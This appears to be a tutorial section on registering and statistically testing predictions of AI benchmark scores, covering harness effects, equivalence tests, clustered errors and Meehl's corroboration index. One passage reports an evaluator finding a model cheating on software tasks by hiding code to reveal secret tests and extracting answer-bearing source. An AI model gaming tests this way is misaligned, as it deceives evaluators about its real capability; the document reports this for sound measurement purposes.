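Training history doesn't reverse a large drop in scores from one set of tasks to another, even when it affects the two sets quite differently, because its effect would have to exceed the whole drop. The size of the drop is still hard to predict. For example, the five Dreamer agents had different curricula, which changed how far their scores fell on hidden targets in the Grid task, but all five scores still fell.

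Small differences between models are less reliable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from training on artificial strings of symbols before they train on text. It compares pairs of models that share a seed, one trained with this step and one without. Across three seeds, the average score without the step varied by 0.5 points, while the step added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so its direction depended on the seed.

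### When training reverses a contrast

The two maze agents show how a larger contrast can fail. Both did much worse on the circular maze than on the 3×3 maze, with drops of 31 and 37 points. But a prediction that agents would find the 3×3 maze harder than the 2×2 maze would have been right about only one of them. The agent that had practised on 2×2 mazes scored 99% on the 2×2 maze and 78% on the 3×3 maze, while the other scored 64% and 70%. Practice had raised the first agent's score on the 2×2 maze much more than its score on the 3×3 maze.

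Differences in format can have the same effect in language models. On ARC Challenge, newer and older models scored almost equally in the cloze version but 12 points apart when the options were listed. The effect of changing the format therefore also differed by about 12 points between the groups, although the questions tested the same knowledge.

Such a contrast can appear and shrink again during a single training run. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when a language model learns to answer questions about the same facts in different formats. The model could complete sentences after about 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but needed 868,000 for a negated form of multiple choice. An evaluator who compared the last two formats after 50,000 steps would probably find little difference, because the model could do neither. The difference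 would be clear after 500,000 steps and might be small again by the end of training.

Leaked items can also create a difference in scores. If the control tasks come from an old public benchmark and the test tasks are new, a model may do worse on the test tasks simply because the control tasks were in its training data.

An evaluator can reduce these risks by writing the test and control tasks at the same time, in the same format, and keeping both private until the test. Trying the contrast on several models with different training histories also helps. If its direction differs between models, the evaluator should not predict a direction for a new model without knowing how that model was trained.

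### When the developer does not disclose the data

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the training data of most recent models are not public. They add that detecting what a model has seen is notoriously difficult and that existing methods only partly succeed. An outside evaluator therefore usually has to make predictions without knowing the training history.

Training history is least of a problem when an evaluator predicts a model's results on new tasks from its own earlier results, because those results already include the effects of its training. The evaluator doesn't need to know what the training was if it helped about equally with the old and new tasks. If the old tasks were public and the new ones are private, leaks may have raised only the old scores, which would make the prediction too high. Using unpublished tasks for both avoids this. Evaluators can also use contrasts between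 newly written, matched tasks without knowing the training data, for the reasons above.

Predicting the score of the developer's next model is harder. The evaluator can use the earlier models in the family, but has to allow for an unannounced change in the training data. It is safer to predict only that the next model will do better than the last one, but this can also fail if the developer has shifted the training data towards other tasks.

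If the developer has released the model's parameters, the evaluator can still equalize the training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this for their 56 models without needing the original data. The evaluator may have no way to train a model that is available only through a paid service. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt is not a good substitute. The models in the Dominguez-Olmedo study saw five examples before each MMLU or GSM8K question, and the gaps of 7 and 19 points remained.

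Without the training data, an outsider cannot say why two developers' models differ. A 7-point lead on MMLU could come from a better architecture, better training text or more training on multiple-choice questions. Testing both models in the cloze format would help show whether multiple-choice training contributed, but the evaluator would need the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, which a paid service may not provide.

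A developer could help without publishing its data by checking for leaked test items and reporting how many it found, as *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recommends. Suppose a model scores 64% and the developer reports that 4% of the test items were in its training data. Even if the model got all of those right, it still got (64 − 4)/96, or 62.5%, of the others right. The reported leaks therefore raised its score by at most 1.5 points, and the evaluator could allow for that in the tolerance.

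## Testing a numerical prediction against results

An evaluator who widens a tolerance to allow for leaked items or an unknown training history has to do so before seeing the score. Otherwise the evaluator can stretch the tolerance to cover almost any miss. *Registering* a prediction means recording it, and every choice that could affect the result, in a dated document that other people can check later. A registration for the 64% prediction might look like this:

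| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of tasks passed, with one attempt at each |
| Model | The version released on a stated date, at a stated level of reasoning effort |
| Task set | 2,200 tasks drawn at random from a named private pool |
| Harness | Named software and version, no internet access, at most 50 steps per task |
| Scoring rule | An automatic checker decides, but exploiting a fault in the checker counts as a failure |
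| Prediction | 64%, give or take 3 points |
| Statistical test | Equivalence test at the 5% level |
| Baseline | The previous model's score |

The *harness* is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory handling and limits. The model's entry needs a version because developers update models without changing their names. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends "version-locked" evaluation for future research.

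Anyone predicting a published score should also name the source of the score and the date on which the prediction will be judged. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's forecasts with the results on several benchmarks. After publishing it, Epoch AI corrected the result for OSWorld, a test of using a computer, from 66.3% to 72.6%. A forecast with a 3-point tolerance could have been right before the correction and wrong after it.

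### One model, twelve scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, the organization behind it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

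| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A prediction that "GPT-6 Astra will score 64% on ARC-AGI-3, give or take 3 points" would have been correct in only one of these twelve conditions. Specifying only the harness in advance would not have been enough, because scores on the Standard harness range from 17.5% to 62.7%. The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the highest of six scores on their harness, and they come from different effort levels.

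Some directional predictions also depend on the choice of harness and reasoning effort. "More reasoning effort will raise the score" is right on the Standard harness from low effort upwards, but the model scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly changes the score. By contrast, "The Provider Adapter will raise the score" is right at every effort level.

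An evaluator who ignores the harness can also misjudge progress between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best was 62.7%, so the like-for-like gain was 55 points, not 92. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July how much it helps to retain reasoning and condense conversations.

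Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize made its own directional prediction that AI systems would still need more actions than people to solve a game. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports this result only for the Provider Adapter, so it is unclear whether the prediction would also have failed on the Standard harness.

### Scoring a model that cheats

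In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon* on software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

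The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If nobody had chosen the scoring rule in advance, the same data could support predictions of 11, 70 or 300 hours. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without any data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable, so it isn't a neutral alternative.

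A registered rule would have prevented anyone from choosing among the three estimates afterwards, but it would not have made the measurement precise. Even under METR's standard rule, the interval is compatible with predictions of both 6 and 35 hours, and METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The registration should therefore also state when the test will not count, for example if the model cheats on more than 5% of attempts. It should define cheating too. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. According to METR, the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, which is another reason to register the prompts.

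### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

A common way to check a numerical prediction registered before the result is to test whether the measured score differs significantly from the predicted one. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, points out that a significant result counts against a theory that predicts a number but in favour of one that predicts only a direction. This contrast underlies the paradox he described in 1967. However, a wrong numerical prediction can pass this check if the test is too small to detect the difference.

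A model predicted to pass 64% of tasks might pass 27 out of 50, or 54%. If its true pass rate were 64%, chance alone would produce a miss at least this large nearly one time in five, so the difference is not statistically significant, even though the prediction missed by 10 points. An evaluator who counts any nonsignificant difference as a success can make almost any prediction succeed by using few enough tasks.

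With very many tasks, a significance test can reject a prediction that was as close as the evaluator required. Suppose the evaluator predicts a score of 64% and allows an error of 3 points. If the model passes 65.5% of 10,000 tasks, its score is significantly different from 64%, even though the prediction was only 1.5 points off.

Researchers often leave out this kind of calculation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues, who found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

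### The equivalence test

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the prediction is wrong by at least the tolerance, and the data have to rule that out. Because the prediction could be wrong in either direction, the evaluator runs two one-sided tests. For a prediction of 64% with a tolerance of 3 points, these are:

1. Can the data rule out a true pass rate of 61% or less?
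2. Can they rule out a true pass rate of 67% or more?

The prediction succeeds only if one test shows that the true rate is above 61% and another shows that it is below 67%. With each test at the 5% level, both pass when the 90% confidence interval, which is the measured score plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely between those limits. If the true rate is outside this range, the prediction will pass at most about 5% of the time. The prediction has failed if the whole interval is outside the range, and the result is inconclusive if the interval crosses an edge.

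| Questions | Measured score | 90% interval | Significantly different from 64%? | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% | 42.4% to 65.6% | No | Undecided |
| 500 | 64% | 60.5% to 67.5% | No | Undecided |
| 2,200 | 64.5% | 62.8% to 66.2% | No | Succeeds |
| 2,200 | 69% | 67.4% to 70.6% | Yes | Fails |
| 10,000 | 65.5% | 64.7% to 66.3% | Yes | Succeeds |

The second row shows that 500 questions are too few for a tolerance of 3 points, even if the measured score exactly matches the prediction. With 500 questions, the usual 95% margin is 4.2 points, and the 90% margin is still 3.5. With fewer than about 700 questions, no score can pass the test.

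Passing reliably takes more. To have an 80% chance of success when the prediction is exactly right, the evaluator needs

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.64 × 0.36 / 0.03² ≈ 2,200 independent questions.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level. The 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of failure, split equally between scores that are too high and too low.

Predictions are rarely exactly right, so this is a minimum. If the true pass rate is 65%, it is only 2 points from the nearest edge of the tolerance, and the evaluator needs about 3,500 questions. At 66%, the evaluator needs about 13,900. Software can help with planning, but the user has to check what it calculates. For example, the Python library in *evalci* (2026) calculates how many items a test needs to detect a gap between two models, which is a different problem from showing that a score is close to a predicted value.

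Evaluators could check only whether the measured score is between 61% and 67%. That is the right check if the prediction was only about the score on one fixed set of questions, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's true pass rate. With 500 questions, a model whose true rate is 60% would score in that range about one time in three.

### Related questions

The figure of 2,200 assumes independent questions, but many benchmarks ask several about the same passage, or the same question in several languages. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of those questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a *clustered standard error*, a correction from the social sciences:

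SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If its scores on related questions are no more alike than its scores on unrelated ones, the products roughly cancel out.

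Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. The last column of the table applies the results to the 64% prediction by multiplying 2,200 by the square of the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Questions needed if equally related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,700 |
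| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, translated | 0.86 | 1.62 | 7,800 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 20,500 |

MGSM's 2,500 questions therefore give about as much precision as 700 independent ones, which is barely enough for a score of exactly 64% to pass the equivalence test. An evaluator who can write more questions should base them on new passages or problems rather than add to existing groups.

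If new questions are expensive, the evaluator can have the model answer each question several times and use its average score on the question. This removes some of the randomness in the model's answers. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from which questions happen to be in the test. (The repeated answers must not count as extra questions, since they are as closely related as questions can be.)

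Miller advises against lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how often it chooses a less likely answer, to reduce randomness. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly across the questions from one third to 100%. It averages 67% at the normal temperature. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its likelier answer and scores 75%. A prediction of 67% with a 3-point tolerance would fail at zero because of this one setting, so the registration should include the temperature.

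A prediction can also put a number on a gap, such as "model A will beat model B by 5 points, give or take 3". Two independent scores have twice the variance of one, so the evaluator needs about 4,400 questions per model. If both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can analyse the difference on each question. Miller's formula for the standard error is then

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × *r*)

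where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance halves and 2,200 questions are enough again.

### Grading a near miss

Pass-or-fail verdicts treat a miss of half a point and a miss of 30 points alike. Meehl wanted a grade that gives credit for coming close, and more credit the more the prediction had ruled out. Meehl (1992), in *Cliometric Metatheory*, restates an index he had proposed two years earlier:

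*C* = (1 − *I*/*S*) × (1 − *D*/*S*)

*S* is the range of results that seemed possible beforehand, which Meehl called the *Spielraum*. *I* is the width of the interval the theory allows, so the first factor measures how much of that range the prediction ruled out. *D* is the distance from the result to the nearest edge of the interval, or zero if the result is inside, so the second factor measures how close the result came to the interval. Meehl thought scientists already combine the two informally when they call a prediction "remarkably precise".

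ohexel gives an example with a quantity that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One theory predicts that it will be above 0, another that it will be between 0.1 and 0.3, and the result is 0.4. The directional prediction is correct, and the narrow one has missed. On Meehl's index, they score as follows:

| Prediction | Share ruled out | Closeness | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 1 − 1/2 = 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
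| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95 | 0.86 |

A numerical prediction that narrowly misses ranks far above a directional prediction that is correct. This seems fair if all values from −1 to 1 were about equally plausible. When the plausible range is narrower, the directional prediction can rank higher.

Suppose a model scored 64% on a test and two people predict its successor's score. One predicts only that it will be higher, and the other predicts 64%, give or take 3 points. The new model scores 68%. If any result from 0% to 100% was possible, the directional prediction gets 0.64 and the numerical one 0.93. But if everyone had expected a score between 59% and 69%, the directional prediction gets 0.50 and the numerical one 0.36, because its tolerance covered six of the ten plausible points. The evaluator therefore has to register *S*, the range of possible results, too, and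 justify it from the results of similar models.

The index also favors bold guesses. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a prediction of exactly 50% rules out every other result and can never miss by more than 50 points. It therefore scores at least 0.50 on every test, which is the score for correctly predicting which half of the scale the result will fall in. The index also doesn't account for the number of questions on the test, so a close result might be luck. Meehl called his indexes crude and wanted people to judge them by how well they work. An evaluator can use this one to compare predictions about the same result, but should not treat 0.8 as a good grade without knowing what a guess would have scored.

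Meehl's measure of a theory's track record is its average index over many tests. Nalborczyk explains in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* that Meehl suggested reporting the number of tests beside the average, because ten excellent predictions are stronger evidence for a theory than one.

### Many predictions at once

For predictions about individual tasks, where the result is a pass or a failure, the evaluator can again use the Brier score, the average squared error. Its main advantage is that forecasters do best by being honest. If a forecaster believes that the chance of a pass is *p* but states *q*, the expected Brier score is

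*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If the evaluator scored forecasts by the average size of the error, without squaring it, someone who believed that the chance was 64% would do best by stating 100%.

The Brier score also separates forecasters who predict the total equally well. In the next example, an agent passes 45 of 50 easy tasks and 19 of 50 hard ones, for a total of 64.

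| Forecaster | Stated chance on easy tasks | Stated chance on hard tasks | Predicted passes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 64% | 64% | 64 | 0.230 |
| Ben | 90% | 38% | 64 | 0.163 |
| Cleo | 99% | 10% | 54.5 | 0.206 |

Ana and Ben both predicted the overall pass rate exactly, but Ben also knew which tasks were harder. Each group's pass rate is 26 points from the overall average, and because he predicted both rates correctly, his Brier score is better than Ana's by 0.26², or 0.068. Cleo separated the groups too, but she lost 0.043 of that improvement because she was badly *calibrated*. The agent passed 90% of the tasks to which she gave a 99% chance, and 38% of those to which she gave 10%. Her prediction of the total missed by almost 10 points, yet her Brier score is still better than Ana's. Her predictions are more useful than Ana's for finding which tasks the agent will fail,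 but less useful for estimating the total.

Calibration also applies to predicted ranges. If a forecaster gives 80% ranges for 20 benchmark scores, about 16 of the results should fall inside. If only 13 do, that is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster would get 13 or fewer about 9% of the time. The same forecaster would get 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

These percentages assume that the 20 results are independent, which they won't be if they all come from the same model. If that model is stronger than expected, it will probably beat most of the forecasts. A forecaster can show calibration more convincingly with predictions about several models released at different times.

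Making many predictions also gives an evaluator more chances to succeed by luck. Holm's procedure, which *evalci* offers for comparisons between models, corrects for this. With ten predictions, the evaluator ranks the results from the smallest *p*-value, which is the strongest evidence, to the largest. The first *p*-value must be no higher than 5%/10, or 0.5%, the second no higher than 5%/9, and so on until one exceeds its limit. That prediction and all those ranked after it count as unproven. The library applies the correction to every comparison, including those a user might be tempted to leave out of the report. For the same reason, the registration should list all the predictions.

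### Could it have come out otherwise?

In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler objected to treating a close match between a theory and data as support for the theory. They were writing about theories with free parameters, which are numbers that researchers adjust to make the theory fit. They argued that a good fit alone doesn't show readers which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, or whether any of them were plausible in the first place.

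The linking function for the Grid task includes one number that nobody can observe directly, the probability that the agent remembers the right hole. For an agent that steers correctly 70.4% of the time, raising this probability from 0 to 1 raises the predicted pass rate on four-hole tasks from 18% to 70%. If the agent passes 44% of these tasks, an evaluator can set the probability to 0.5 and get a perfect fit. This fit is not evidence for the function, because the evaluator could have matched a pass rate of 25% or 65% just as well by choosing a different probability.

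The evaluator can then keep the probability at 0.5 and predict pass rates of 40% with eight holes and 38% with twelve. The function could now fail this test. A plausible rival account is that having many holes confuses the agent, which might then pass only 25% of the twelve-hole tasks. With 100 twelve-hole tasks, the 95% margin of error around 38% is 9.5 points, so the result would usually count against one of the two accounts. With only 20 tasks, the margin is 21 points, and the result could easily fit both.

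Roberts and Pashler's objection applies even to forecasts of benchmark scores, which developers make before the model exists. A prediction within 2 points of the result is unimpressive if anyone could have made it. The simplest protection is to register a baseline forecast that requires no theory, such as the previous model's score, the score of a similar model from another developer, or a straight line through the last few results.

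One can express the improvement as a *skill score*:

skill = 1 − (error of the prediction / error of the baseline)

Skill is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one that only matches the baseline. Xu and colleagues' method had an average error of 1.55 points when it used a similar model's results. Copying that model's score gave an average error of 2.62 points, so the method's skill was 0.41. Without those results, its skill was about zero. Ben's skill relative to Ana, calculated from their Brier scores, is 0.29.

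If the theory predicts 64% and the baseline predicts 66%, the evaluator needs about 3,500 questions to have a good chance of telling which is closer. It may be easier to find tasks on which the two predictions differ by 10 points, since about 140 questions would then be enough.

Forecasters do not always use even the simplest baseline. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecasts were close for most benchmarks but 20 points too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI's reviewer guesses that the Cybench forecasts were too low partly because forecasters did not extend existing trends.

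### Exercise: a forecast of 14%

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about AI. It asked them to predict the best accuracy any AI system will reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming-contest problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts were low, but the panel disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

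Suppose the experts' median forecast for this year is 14% and a new model solves 5 of 15 problems, or 33%. Was the forecast wrong?

The forecast of 14% was 19 points too low, but 15 problems are too few to estimate a model's true pass rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 62%, which includes both the forecast and the 60% that the optimistic superforecasters expected years later. The result is therefore not significantly different from either figure by the usual two-sided test.

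A one-sided test leads to a different conclusion. If the true pass rate were 14%, the model would solve 5 or more problems 4.8% of the time, just under the 5% level. An evaluator could therefore reject the forecast only if they had registered the question "Is 14% too low?" rather than "Is 14% wrong?" An evaluator who chose the test after seeing the result could reach either conclusion.

The result could not have confirmed the forecast either. With 15 problems, the possible scores are 6.7 percentage points apart, and the only one within 3 points of 14% is 2 out of 15. A model with a true pass rate of 14% would get that score 29% of the time. An equivalence test with a 3-point tolerance would need about 1,150 problems to have an 80% chance of success.

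Before counting this as a miss, an evaluator would also have to know what the experts were asked. The 15 problems might be a new batch, harder or easier than the ones the experts had in mind. The model might have had ten attempts at each problem when the question allowed one. If the question was about the best score by the end of the year, a score in March could show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. The evaluator should check these auxiliary assumptions before blaming the experts' view of AI progress.

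The experts' other forecasts provide stronger evidence about them. In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Luck on one set of 15 problems can't easily explain errors in the same direction on several benchmarks, though the errors may share a cause, such as one unexpectedly strong generation of models.
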